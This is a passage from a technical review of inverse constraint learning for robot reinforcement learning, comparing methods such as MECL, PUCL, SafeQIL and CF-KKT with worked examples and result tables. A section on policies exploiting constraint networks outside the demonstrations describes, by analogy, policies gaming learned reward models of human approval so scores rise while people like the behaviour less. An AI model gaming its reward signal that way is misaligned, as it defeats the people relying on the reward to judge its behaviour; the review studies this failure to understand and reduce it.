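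The reverse bound is correct and, when expanded, equals the sum of the exact forward and reverse divergences (0.62 + 0.53 = 1.15 in the first row). Keeping it below 2.5 therefore keeps the forward KL below 2.5, far under the separate limit of 10. This makes the faulty forward test unnecessary, and its error doesn't let the policies drift too far apart. But the error can stop training unnecessarily. In the last row, the network becomes slightly more permissive everywhere and the policy doesn't change, but the printed forward bound exceeds 10.

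A limit of 2.5 still allows φ to change greatly for a single trajectory. In the three-trajectory example, φ(A) can fall from 1 to about 0.02 before the updates stop. The same limit is tight over a HalfCheetah trajectory of 1,000 steps, because the divergence between trajectories is the sum of the divergences between action choices at each step. It allows an average of 0.0025 per step, while PPO's target in these experiments was 0.01.

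#### The HalfCheetah ablation

Anwar and colleagues tested importance weights and early stopping on HalfCheetah by removing either or both and varying the number of constraint updates after each policy step. They ran five seeds and compared reward and violations with the full method's best results. They conclude from the training curves that both components are important to MECL's success.

Importance weights have no effect on the first update, because the old and new networks are still the same and every weight is 1. The ablation supports correcting for outdated samples in general, but it doesn't test the particular formulas, because it includes no comparison with whole-trajectory weights, weights divided by their mean or the exact forward KL.

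### Off-policy learning, regularisation and resets

PPO throws away its data after each policy update. An off-policy learner such as soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old steps and trains on them repeatedly, so it usually needs fewer new simulator steps. In constraint learning, however, stored costs become outdated whenever the constraint network changes, though stored rewards remain valid.

Hugessen and colleagues tried to reimplement MECL with SAC and got worse results than an existing PPO version. SAC worked better after they removed λ and let the cost network learn costs of any size, so off-policy data can't be the whole problem. Their algorithm recalculates the cost of stored steps with the current network each time it uses them. Its critics, the networks that predict future reward and cost, may still lag behind the updated costs.

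They tested three ways to stabilise this simpler two-level loop on the benchmark's five robots, with five seeds and 5 million simulator steps per run. The most effective was a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's steps. The constraint network minimises

E_D[c] − E_π[c] + E_D[c²],

where D is the expert's data and each average is per step. If the policy takes a particular step twice as often as the expert, the lowest loss is at c = 0.5 for that step. Without the squared term, its cost would keep rising for as long as the policy took the step more often. Costs can still grow freely where the expert never goes.

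Compared with clipping the costs to a fixed range and rescaling the rewards, this penalty significantly improved feasible reward on three of four summary measures: the mean, the mean of the middle half of runs, and the average shortfall from expert performance. The median did not improve significantly. The largest gain in feasible reward was on Walker. Violations rose slightly, but not significantly.

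The second change was to use separate critics for reward and cost, as PPO-Lagrange does. The nominal reward never changes, so its critic can keep what it has learned while the cost critic adapts to the changing constraint. The third change was to reset the last layer of the networks periodically. Early in training, the constraint network has learned little, so the policy and critics mostly learn to pursue the nominal reward, and networks tend to become less adaptable as training continues.

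Neither separate critics nor resets helped alone. Separate critics slightly reduced feasible reward and resets slightly increased violations, though these effects were mostly within the noise. Combining the two gave a small improvement that was significant on only some measures. Hugessen and colleagues suggest that the combination helps because it resets the cost critic but not the reward critic. The gains were larger on HalfCheetah and the pendulum, but varied widely between seeds.

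All versions with separate critics also trained on reward alone for 500,000 steps before using the cost critic, so the constraint step has a competent policy to compare with the expert from the start. Hugessen and colleagues tuned only the constraint network's learning rate separately for each robot. By contrast, MECL uses different settings for λ on its two robots, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 1 for HalfCheetah, and a learning rate of 1 and a starting value of 0.1 for Ant.

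### What the convergence proofs cover

The convergence theorem for ISCL covers only its ideal procedure, not the practical version, which uses a mixture of past policies. Other proofs allow more realistic updates but also leave out part of the neural algorithm.

Baert and colleagues prove that the policy step converges when the cost function and multipliers stay fixed and the number of actions is finite. They add the policy's entropy to each step's reward and subtract the cost, which turns the problem into an ordinary unconstrained one. Repeated updates to Q then converge to the long-run value of the current policy. A better policy exists unless the current one is already optimal, so alternating between evaluation and improvement leads to the optimal policy.

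With finitely many actions, the entropy at each step lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of actions, which keeps the combined reward bounded. Entropy has no lower bound when actions are continuous, because it falls toward negative infinity as the policy concentrates on a single torque. With γ = 0.99, policy evaluation needs about 69 updates to guarantee that the error in Q halves, so the cost function must change slowly for the policy to keep up. The guarantee for the whole loop therefore requires the policy to update faster than the multipliers.

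For the policy step with continuous actions, Liu and colleagues cite a result that the constrained problem has no duality gap, even though it isn't convex. Solving for the best λ therefore gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. In the round 2 example, the best λ is 0.1 and both values are 1.1. But the best λ isn't enough to select the right policy, because at λ = 0.1 every mixture of A and B scores 1.1, including always taking A, whose cost is ten times the budget.

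*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* claims guarantees on the learned policy's performance and constraint satisfaction. The guarantees rely on regret bounds, which limit how much worse a sequence of choices can do than the best single choice in hindsight. In a suitable game, low regret makes the average of the choices approach a solution even if individual choices keep cycling. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the bounds require a compact set of cost functions, which rules out costs that can grow without limit, and that they often don't hold for neural constraint networks in any case.

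Some newer methods have fewer components. Yue and colleagues analyse one that replaces the constraint with a correction to the reward, and find that it needs fewer samples but may not keep the policy safe in a new environment.

Zhang and colleagues' CF-KKT (2026) trains its constraint network before any policy, so neither is updated in response to the other. But alternating updates help find gaps in the constraint, because each new policy is trained toward reward that the current constraint fails to block, and the next constraint update can use the resulting trajectories. CF-KKT relies on its dynamics model alone to find those gaps, and a policy later trained on the finished constraint may exploit others.

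## Policies that exploit the constraint network outside the demonstrations

A constraint network outputs a value of φ for every state and action, but training checks those values only where there are data. In MECL, Anwar and colleagues compute the gradient and regulariser only from the demonstrations and the current policy's trajectories. For other states and actions, φ depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and chance.

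A policy that seeks reward avoids regions where φ is too low, and may lose some reward as a result, but it goes to regions where φ is too high if they offer a lot of reward.

### Three networks with the same training loss

Suppose a robot moves along a line and the true constraint forbids x < −3. The expert's data cover x from 0 to 5, and the early policies' data cover −6 to −3. Network A computes φ = sigmoid(2x + 3). Networks B and C each add one ReLU unit:

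B: φ = sigmoid(2x + 3 + 5 · ReLU(−x − 8))

C: φ = sigmoid(2x + 3 − 10 · ReLU(x − 5))

B's extra unit outputs zero unless x is below −8, and C's outputs zero unless x is above 5. All three networks therefore agree at every training point, so any loss that is computed from only those points is the same for all of them.

| x | Data | True φ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | none | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
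| 5 | expert | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | expert | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| −2 | none | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| −4 | early policies | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −6 | early policies | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −20 | none | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Network B allows everything below about −12.3. The early policies never got that far, but a later one may be able to reach −20. Suppose the robot covers 0.5 units per step backwards and 0.3 forwards, its reward is the distance it covers, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps with λ = 1. Running forwards earns 300 at almost no cost under either network, while running backwards earns 500 before costs. Under A, nearly every backward step costs 1, so the robot runs forwards. Under B, it incurs a cost on only about 22 steps before it passes −12.3. Running backwards then earns about 478 after costs, so the robot does that and spends almost the whole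 episode in the forbidden region.

A budget near zero would prevent this if λ, the weight on cost, could still rise, because running backwards is no longer worthwhile once λ is above about 9. Some methods fix this weight instead; *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* uses values between 0.2 and 1. Even a strict budget doesn't help if the agent can start beyond the high-cost band or, with more than one dimension, go around it.

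### Closing and reopening a gap

If the policy finds the gap during training, the next constraint step includes its trajectories and lowers φ along them. How quickly φ falls depends on the loss. MECL lowers log φ, whose derivative with respect to the sigmoid's input is 1 − φ, so the gradient is smallest where the network rates a state most likely to be allowed. For network B at x = −20, 1 − φ is about 10⁻¹⁰, so MECL gets practically no signal there.

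The gap can still close from its edge, because the robot also passes through positions between −8 and −12, where the extra ReLU unit is active and φ is low. Training on these steps reduces the unit's weight, and the gap disappears once that weight falls from 5 to 2. PUCL's cross-entropy loss has a derivative equal to φ for states labelled infeasible, so its gradient is largest where the network wrongly gives those states a φ near 1.

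Peng and Billard point out that alternation produces new trajectories mostly around the boundary of the current constraint network. It therefore refines that boundary efficiently, but it tests only the routes that the current policy can find. Ending the policy step early to save time may leave better routes untested.

The constraint network is frozen once training ends, so its remaining gaps stay open. A designer may then train a policy on it for longer, switch to a better algorithm, change the goal or use another robot. Each of these changes starts a new search for reward, which may find those gaps.

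### Direct evidence and the analogy with reward models

The clearest example during training is a single MECL run in the memory-replay paper, in which a point robot had to go around an irregular obstacle to reach a target. By iteration 18, MECL had marked most of the forbidden area. By iteration 26, the policy had moved close to the demonstrations, and the constraint network no longer marked some of the forbidden area it had marked earlier. By iteration 30, the policy had shifted into this unmarked part and was violating the true constraint.

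Frozen networks provide further evidence. In their four maze tasks, Zhang and colleagues turned each learned constraint into a map. A planner found the shortest route through the cells the map allowed, and a controller followed it. The table compares results on the true map with those on maps from ICSDICE, the offline method that reweights recorded data, and from CF-KKT. "Violations" is the share of time steps inside the true forbidden region.

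| Maze | Violations, true map | Reward, true map | Violations, ICSDICE | Reward, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Reward, CF-KKT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle | 0.018 | −58.2 | 0.174 | −45.8 | 0.042 | −55.6 |
| Wide | 0.032 | −70.2 | 0.200 | −63.4 | 0.085 | −68.5 |
| Disk | 0 | −48.5 | 0.140 | −47.1 | 0.080 | −48.3 |
| Zigzag | 0.060 | −68.3 | 0.209 | −56.4 | 0.093 | −62.4 |

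In every maze, both learned maps led to more reward and more violations than the true map. This is the pattern expected from exploitation, because a map that was merely inaccurate could equally have lengthened the routes. With ICSDICE's maps, the agent also reached the goal slightly less often, so its higher reward didn't come from finishing more trips. All these violations were outside the demonstrations, because the expert never entered the forbidden region. But the mazes have only two position coordinates, and Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments to compare methods, not to measure exploitation. The results on the true map also show that some violations come from the controller cutting corners.

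Other results are ambiguous. In the experiments for SafeQIL, a method that learns cautious values instead of a constraint, MECL earned a reward of 23.2 at a cost of 62.6 on one navigation task, close to the 23.6 and 61.0 of unconstrained PPO with matching settings. The policy may have found gaps in the constraint, or the network may never have learned a useful one. By contrast, Anwar and colleagues report that frozen constraints transferred successfully to new robots, but those constraints were thresholds on a single coordinate, which suit a network like A.

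The argument that policies exploit constraint networks outside the demonstrations rests mostly on an analogy with learned reward models, where the problem is much better documented. When a policy is trained for long enough against a model of human approval, its score can keep rising while people like its behaviour less. Reward models and constraint networks are both reliable only near their training data, and in both cases training favours policies that exploit the errors.

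Exploiting a constraint network is only partly like exploiting a learned reward model, because a sigmoid keeps the cost between 0 and 1. An error can remove a cost but can't add a reward, so the policy gains only where the known reward is already high. A faulty reward model, by contrast, can reward worthless behaviour. This difference may not help much in practice, since a constraint matters most where breaking it earns a high reward.

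Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward in CF-KKT with a neural approximation trained to predict its values. On HalfCheetah, violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per 1,000-step episode. Training the approximation to match the reward's slope as well reduced them to 51. A reward model can fit the data and still cause errors in a method that depends on how the reward changes between data points. However, this is a failure of constraint learning, not a case of a policy exploiting a reward model.

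### Forbidding everything unfamiliar

Network C makes the opposite error. It keeps the robot out of the forbidden region but also forbids everything beyond about x = 6.6, so the robot has to stop soon after the expert's data end at x = 5. Liu, Luo and colleagues describe the problem in a way that gives this caution some support. They say it is reasonable to infer that places no expert visited are unsafe, and they interpret φ as the probability that a step lies within the demonstration support. But an expert may also not visit a place because it offers no reward or because the recording ended.

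PUCL's distance threshold controls this trade-off. With a low threshold, PUCL labels more of the policy's states infeasible, and at zero it forbids almost every state missing from the demonstrations. Raising the threshold leaves more of the forbidden region unlabelled. If the demonstrations run close to the true boundary, even a sensible threshold can put the learned boundary too far from them. PUCL therefore labels one more state from each policy trajectory infeasible, the one closest to those already labelled.

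Peng and Billard compared reinforcement learning with dynamical system modulation as the policy step on the three-dimensional obstacle task. Modulation bends the robot's planned velocity so that the robot can't cross the learned boundary. The table gives averages over 15 runs.

| Policy step | Forbidden points found | Marked points truly forbidden | Unsafe steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 94.2% | 47.6% | 0.47% |
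| Modulation | 99.9% | 42.1% | 0.15% |

For every 100 forbidden points, the first version found about 94 and wrongly marked 104 safe points as forbidden. The second found nearly all 100 but wrongly marked 137 safe points. The difference in unsafe steps between the two versions is smaller than the spread between runs. Modulation guarantees that the policy obeys the learned constraint, but the policy can still enter forbidden regions that the constraint misses. Peng and Billard also reused a frozen network to steer a robot around four cups from new starting points to new goals. They show the paths but report no violation rate.

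The memory-replay paper tries to reduce over-restriction by lowering a classifier's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.3. At 0.2, a state stays allowed as long as the policy visits it less than four times as often as the expert. The method assumes that the expert and the policy visit safe states in similar proportions. The lower cut-off helps in states that both visit, but it provides no information about states that neither has visited.

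#### Distance and density penalties

PUCL has the same limitation because it labels only states that a policy has visited, so its classifier has to extrapolate at x = −20. Applying the distance rule to every new state would forbid −20, which is 20 units from the nearest demonstration, but no threshold classifies every position correctly. The forbidden position −4 is 4 units from the demonstrations and the safe position 10 is 5 units away, so any threshold that forbids the first also forbids the second.

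A density penalty replaces distance with a state's probability under a model of the expert's data. Gaurav and colleagues use such a model to reweight trajectories in ISCL. Peng and Billard tested a version of PUCL that fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the demonstrations and labelled the least likely policy states infeasible. This version performed worse than the distance rule, possibly because 4 to 10 demonstrations were too few to fit the mixture well. Even a better density model would not distinguish rare behaviour from forbidden behaviour.

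### Generating the missing violations

CF-KKT makes its examples of violations by taking 24-step pieces of the demonstrations, changing the actions at random, and predicting the results with its dynamics model. It makes 64 variations of each piece and keeps those whose predicted reward, plus an estimate of the reward still to come, is higher than the same total for the expert's actions. It then trains the constraint network to give each of these variations a high average cost.

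Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variation must break the constraint if the expert is optimal and both predictions are exact. In practice, neither prediction is exact. The estimate of later reward is based only on the expert's states, so it has to extrapolate when the variation leaves those states.

The selection nevertheless worked well in the robot tests, where between 92% and 100% of the selected trajectories contained a real violation. Violations often took time to develop. On HalfCheetah, none of the selected trajectories broke the constraint on the first step, but 83% did so on the last. Raising the average cost therefore also penalises harmless early steps.

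To see what each training signal contributed, Zhang and colleagues measured how many steps in the non-expert data each version allowed.

| Task | Truly safe | Optimality conditions only | Generated trajectories only | Full CF-KKT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, joint limit | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
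| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The network allowed too much on four of the five tasks when trained with the optimality conditions alone, and it forbade everything when trained with the generated trajectories alone. The full method came closer to the true share than the optimality conditions alone on both Ant tasks and Walker. It still allowed too little on all five tasks, with the largest shortfall on Hopper, where it allowed about half the true share.

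A constraint that forbids everything doesn't reliably prevent violations either. When CF-KKT used only the generated trajectories, the HalfCheetah policy broke no constraints but earned −3, while the full method earned 2,338 with 54 violating steps per episode. On the joint-limited Ant, the policy broke the constraint on 163 steps, compared with 15 for the full method. This is probably because policy training used only the recorded steps the constraint allowed, and with none left, the policy learned neither the task nor how to avoid violations.

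CF-KKT covers only states reachable within 24 predicted steps. A policy that runs for 1,000 steps can go much further, into states where the constraint network is extrapolating again.

### Cautious values in unfamiliar states

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, which introduced SafeQIL, argues that a policy can favor steps with φ near 0.5 if their reward is high, although it doesn't measure how often this happens. It also argues that multiplying φ over a trajectory is too strict, because one unfamiliar step marks the whole trajectory as unsafe and the agent gets no credit for returning to safety.

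SafeQIL therefore judges each state separately. A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the reward for a step becomes

R = φ(s) r(s,a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s).

With a task reward of 1, R is 0.89 when φ = 0.9, 0.15 when φ = 0.5 and −1.97 when φ = 0.1, so an agent can recover lost value by returning to familiar states. But with a task reward of 10, R is still 4.65 when φ = 0.5, which may be high enough for the agent to enter such a state.

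To limit this incentive, SafeQIL sets a soft ceiling on the Q-value of an unfamiliar state, equal to the Q-value of a similar demonstrated state. Training penalises the square of any excess, so the Q-value can still end up above the ceiling. In the last example, if the ceiling is 2 and no further reward is to come, a Q-value of 3.77 minimises the combined loss.

A weak point of SafeQIL is its use of cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths, so on a line it gives x = 5 and x = 20 a perfect similarity score. The printed formula also selects the demonstrated state with the lowest similarity, which would be the least suitable one. The intended criterion was presumably the lowest distance.

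The experiments used 40 human demonstrations per task and three seeds. The table gives average reward and safety cost per episode, and its MECL results are from the first of the two settings tested for that method. The human demonstrator's cost was zero on every task.

| Task | Human reward | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | MECL reward | MECL cost | VICRL reward | VICRL cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
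| Reach goals | 11.4 | 5.3 | 34 | 23.2 | 63 | 21.9 | 63 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 | 27.1 | 29 | 28.4 | 178 | 26.3 | 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 | −3.8 | 70 | 0.3 | 222 | −14.1 | 35 |
| Push an object | 7.5 | −0.6 | 57 | 0.0 | 203 | −9.1 | 56 |

VICRL had lower costs than SafeQIL on three tasks, but on the two with buttons and objects this came with very low reward. SafeQIL also had negative reward on both, while the human completed them without any violations. SafeQIL therefore shifts the balance between gaps and over-restriction more than it removes the trade-off.

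In ablations on the first task, removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34 to 45 and lowered the reward from 5.3 to 1.1. Removing the term that raises the value of demonstrated steps lowered the cost to 8 but also lowered the reward to −3.7. Removing the ceiling did not raise the average cost, which was 29, but it increased the spread between seeds from 3 to 14. With only three seeds, this is weak evidence that the ceiling prevents exploitation.

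Most of the methods tended to get worse as the dataset grew to eight times its original size, even though more demonstrations should enlarge the familiar region and make both errors rarer. The paper attributes this to the human's strategy drifting between recording sessions, so similar states came with conflicting actions.

### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble penalty uses several constraint networks trained from different starting weights and raises the cost where they disagree. One form uses the average cost plus one standard deviation. At x = −20, networks A, B and C give costs of 1, 0 and 1, so the penalised cost is 0.67 + 0.47 = 1.14, which closes the gap. At x = 8, they give costs of 0, 0 and 1, and the penalised cost is 0.80 even though the position is safe. The disagreement is equally large in both places because it reflects a lack of data rather than danger.

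Xu and Liu's dropout networks come close to this idea, but UAICRL uses them to train the constraint and doesn't add their disagreement to the policy's cost. An ensemble penalty also depends on the networks making different errors. Networks with the same architecture and training data may extrapolate in the same way, and if they all resemble B, they all assign zero cost to x = −20.

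## Constraint inference compared with learning a reward penalty

MECL and its successors learn a cost c, a multiplier λ and a policy together. The policy depends on c and λ only through their product λc, so subtracting a single learned penalty from the known reward might work just as well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, can learn such a penalty without solving a constrained problem in its inner loop.

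### Why a constrained optimum also maximises a penalised reward

Let π* be the best policy within the budget ε. For any λ ≥ 0,

E_π*[r(τ)] ≤ E_π*[r(τ)] − λ(E_π*[c(τ)] − ε) ≤ max over π of E_π[r(τ) − λc(τ)] + λε.

The first inequality holds because π* is within budget, so the expression in brackets is never positive. The second holds because π* is one of the policies in the maximum. If some λ* makes the two ends equal, both inequalities become equalities. So π* maximises r − λ*c, and it uses its whole budget unless λ* is zero.

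Yue and colleagues cite a theorem that such a λ* exists if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget, which no policy can do when the budget is zero. With finitely many states and actions, λ* exists anyway because the problem is a linear program, but in a continuous space it may not. Suppose an agent chooses a torque a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of √a and a cost of a. With a budget of zero, it must choose a = 0. With a penalty of λa instead, the best torque for any λ above 0.5 is 1/(4λ²), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. A learner that can choose the shape of the penalty avoids this problem, for example by subtracting 2 from the reward for any torque above zero.

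However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the constrained optima are in general only a subset of the policies that maximise the penalised reward. In the soft-constraint example, a policy ten times over budget scored as well as the correct one at λ = 0.1. The two sets of policies are the same if the objective is strictly convex, as it is with an entropy term, because then only one policy is optimal.

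### Dropping the multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues remove λ from the three-level game and solve

max over c, min over π: E_{π_E}[r(τ) − c(τ)] − E_π[r(τ) − c(τ)].

They prove that this game has the same value as the original if the class of cost functions contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Setting λ = 1 in the original game gives the new one, so the original's value is at least as high. It can't be higher, because the class already contains the cost function λc for any λ and c.

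A sigmoid output breaks this condition because it never exceeds 1. If an expert gives up 5 points to avoid one forbidden step, a cost limited to 1 can't account for that choice without a multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues therefore use outputs without an upper limit, although their basic version clips costs to between 0 and 20.

They compared this approach with MECL and the GAIL-style method on the five benchmark robots. Even the basic version broke constraints less often than MECL, significantly so on three of four summary measures, but its gains in feasible reward were not always significant. With the squared penalty on expert costs, separate critics and resets, it was significantly better than MECL on all four measures of reward and three of four measures of violations. Results on individual robots varied widely between seeds, and the confidence intervals for reward were clearly separate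 from MECL's on only three of the five robots.

Earlier work had suggested that methods with a multiplier work better when experts are imperfect. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories violated the constraint. The GAIL-style method collected no feasible reward. Hugessen and colleagues' method and MECL both kept violations near zero, and the former collected more feasible reward in each case, though the difference was significant only at 20%.

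These results show that the multiplier isn't necessary for good performance, but they don't isolate its effect, because the new method trains its policy with SAC and the MECL baseline uses PPO. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the simpler method is always better.

### What each route recovers

Yue and colleagues call the simpler approach inverse reward correction. A correction Δr is acceptable if the expert's policy is optimal for r + Δr. Many corrections meet this condition. If the expert's bridge gives a reward of 1 and the forbidden bridge gives 2, a penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden bridge makes the expert's choice optimal. A bonus of 1.5 on the expert's bridge does too, but it doesn't indicate that the other bridge is forbidden.

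For constraint inference, Yue and colleagues compare the reward of each action with what the expert's policy earns from the same state.

| Action | Its long-run cost, compared with the expert's |
| --- | --- |
| Taken by the expert | Equal |
| Not taken, although it would have earned more | Higher |
| Not taken, and would have earned no more | No higher |

The last row is a version of the minimal-constraint principle. A cost on an unattractive action would leave the expert's policy optimal, so the demonstrations alone don't rule out such a cost.

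The cost is harder to learn than the correction because deciding which row applies requires an estimate of how much more reward each action would have brought than the expert's policy. With K state-action pairs and a permitted error d, the bound on the number of samples is proportional to K/((1−γ)⁴d²) for the correction and K/((1−γ)⁶d²) for the cost. At γ = 0.99, the extra factor of 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000. The bound for the cost also roughly quadruples when the smallest difference in reward between an action and the expert's policy halves.

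Both figures are upper limits, so they don't prove that constraint inference must need more data. The errors are also in different quantities, a reward correction in one case and a cost in the other. The analysis assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the learner can query any state and action, which recorded demonstrations don't allow, and receive both the next state and a sample of what the expert would do in the queried state.

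### Whether a penalty stays safe in a new environment

Yue and colleagues object to the simpler method, learning a reward penalty, mainly because a penalty large enough for one task may be too small for another. Their example is a grid two cells wide and five long, with a reward of 10 at the goal, a discount factor of γ = 0.7 and one forbidden cell on the shortest route. A learned reward correction of −3 on that cell reproduces the expert's detour. In a new environment, the goal is worth 20 and some moves along the detour become unreliable.

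| Environment | Value of entering the forbidden cell | Value of the detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −3 + 4.9 = 1.9 | 2.4 |
| New | −3 + 9.8 = 6.8 | 4.0 |

The agent now walks through the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have caused this, even with reliable moves, because the detour would then be worth only 4.8. A hard constraint on the cell keeps the agent out at any reward.

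The same pattern held on four larger grids. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 during learning and between 2 and 15 afterwards, and the share of random actions rose from 5% to 10%. Reward correction converged faster in the original environments but led to violations in the new ones, while the policies trained on transferred costs ended with no violations. The increase in reward was large, and of the kind most likely to outweigh a fixed penalty.

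However, Hugessen and colleagues propose transferring the learned function as a constraint and finding a new multiplier for the new task, rather than keeping the penalty fixed. They see no loss of transferability in that case. In the example above, the agent would treat the 3 as a cost under a budget of zero, so it would still avoid the forbidden cell. This answers the objection as long as the learned function is a true cost, positive on forbidden steps and zero on the expert's. A function that gives a bonus on the expert's route would not work. Their method encourages true costs by penalising costs on expert steps and shrinking negative outputs, but it doesn't guarantee them. The dispute is therefore more about how the agent uses the learned function in the new task than about how to learn it.

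The safety guarantee for transferred costs is also narrow, since Yue and colleagues prove it only for hard constraints and only for actions that break the constraint and would earn extra reward in both environments. If a forbidden action was unattractive in the original task, it receives no penalty (last row of the table of costs), and a new reward could make it attractive. Neither method has a guarantee under a soft constraint, because an agent can compensate for a costly step elsewhere. Yue and colleagues still argue that costs withstand a change of reward better than reward penalties do.

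A transferred constraint can also be safe but needlessly restrictive. In the extreme case, it blocks everything the expert didn't do. Yue and colleagues bound the performance loss for an agent that maximises entropy as well as reward and visits every feasible state with some minimum frequency. The bound depends on the error in the learned cost, how much the dynamics have changed, and how well the cost already works with the new reward under the old dynamics.

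### What behaviour can identify

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of constraint inference, in which the learner knows the costs and budgets and infers the reward. The penalty argument shows why the inferred reward can't be unique. Suppose the budget is binding and the expert's policy is optimal for reward r with multiplier λ. The policy is then also optimal for r + μc with multiplier λ + μ, for any μ above −λ, because the penalised reward is the same. For example, if a ration determines how much fuel a driver burns, we can't tell from the driver's behaviour whether they enjoy burning it.

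Adding a constant to the reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as does potential shaping, which adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) for any function Φ of the state. Shaping terms cancel along a trajectory, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. But they cancel only under the dynamics used to compute them. Suppose Φ is 10 in one state and 0 everywhere else, γ is 0.9, and an action leads to that state in the original environment. The learned reward then includes 9 points for the action. If the action no longer leads there in a new environment, the agent still gets the 9 points but not the later deductions that cancelled them.

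Yue and colleagues recount earlier results on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which show that the behaviour of a single maximum-entropy expert determines the reward up to shaping, but that a reward is certain to transfer to any dynamics only if the learner knows it up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also warn that a penalised reward may not generalise to new dynamics or new safety constraints. Learned costs have the same weakness, since shaping a cost function also leaves the comparison between policies unchanged.

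### Why several tasks narrow the constraint

Demonstrations of different tasks can reduce this ambiguity, which more demonstrations of the same task can't remove. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* argues that such variety counters the tendency to forbid everything the expert did not do. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether making a sandwich or clearing the table.

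Suppose a building has three doors, P, Q and R, and P is forbidden. On the first task, P, Q and R are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the expert uses Q. A ban on P explains this, but so does a ban on both P and R. On the second task, R is worth more than Q and the expert uses R, which rules out the ban on both. The demonstrations would provide no evidence about a fourth door that was forbidden but worth nothing on either task.

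With πᵢ as the learner's policy on task i, πᴱᵢ as the expert's and rᵢ as the reward, the multi-task game is

minimise Σᵢ (E_{πᴱᵢ}[rᵢ(τ)] − E_{πᵢ}[rᵢ(τ)]) over all πᵢ,

subject to max over c of Σᵢ (E_{πᵢ}[c(τ)] − E_{πᴱᵢ}[c(τ)]) ≤ 0.

The learner alternates as in MECL, but with one policy per task and a single cost function shared across tasks. The condition applies to the sum over tasks, so if each of two experts incurs a cost of 3, one policy could incur 6 and the other none. If the experts never incur the true cost, however, every policy must avoid it too.

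An earlier method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), shows why extra tasks help. It samples trajectories that would have outperformed the expert's, which must therefore be unsafe, and uses an integer program to find unsafe sets consistent with all the data. It can guarantee that part of the learned constraint is correct. For instance, if a better trajectory passes through only one place that no demonstration has shown to be safe, that place must be forbidden. Each new task adds to the places known to be safe, which helps identify the unsafe ones. The method requires known dynamics.

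### States from which failure is unavoidable

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that even with many tasks, the learner can't tell failures apart from the states that inevitably lead to them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* states that this result holds when the constraint is learned exactly and either the expert is maximum-entropy or the demonstrations cover several tasks with a shared constraint.

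A safe maximum-entropy expert never enters a doomed state, because every continuation from there ends in failure. But it gives every safe trajectory some probability, so with unlimited demonstrations it visits every other state it can reach. The boundary between visited and unvisited states is then the boundary of the doomed region. This argument doesn't apply to an expert that always takes its best route, because it visits far fewer states.

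The effect can be large, as in the earlier example of cars with different brakes. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop before a wall, and one that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. A constraint learned from the first car would needlessly keep the second at least 40 metres from the wall at that speed. A constraint learned from the second would let the first car get within 30 metres at that speed, too close to stop before the wall.

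This limits the case for transferring constraints instead of penalties. A learned constraint may still hold when the reward changes but not when the dynamics change. If the dynamics stay the same, the result is an advantage, because an agent that avoids doomed states can always remain safe.

### Training a control barrier function

A safety filter needs exactly this kind of set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a learned constraint to train a barrier function B(s), which is positive at safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows an action only if

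dB/dt ≥ −kB(s), with k > 0.

Far inside the safe set, B may fall quickly. At the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so B can't fall any further and the system can't cross. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to a reference controller's action. The reference controller accounts for the task but not the constraint, so it has the same role as the nominal reward. The method requires known dynamics to calculate dB/dt.

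Training starts with both networks at zero. The algorithm runs the filtered controller, trains the constraint network to output 1 on the states the controller visits and −1 on the expert's states, and repeats these two steps. It then applies a threshold to the constraint network's output to label new trajectories from the unfiltered controller as safe or unsafe, and trains the barrier function on these labels. The table compares this barrier function with one trained on true labels.

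| System | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

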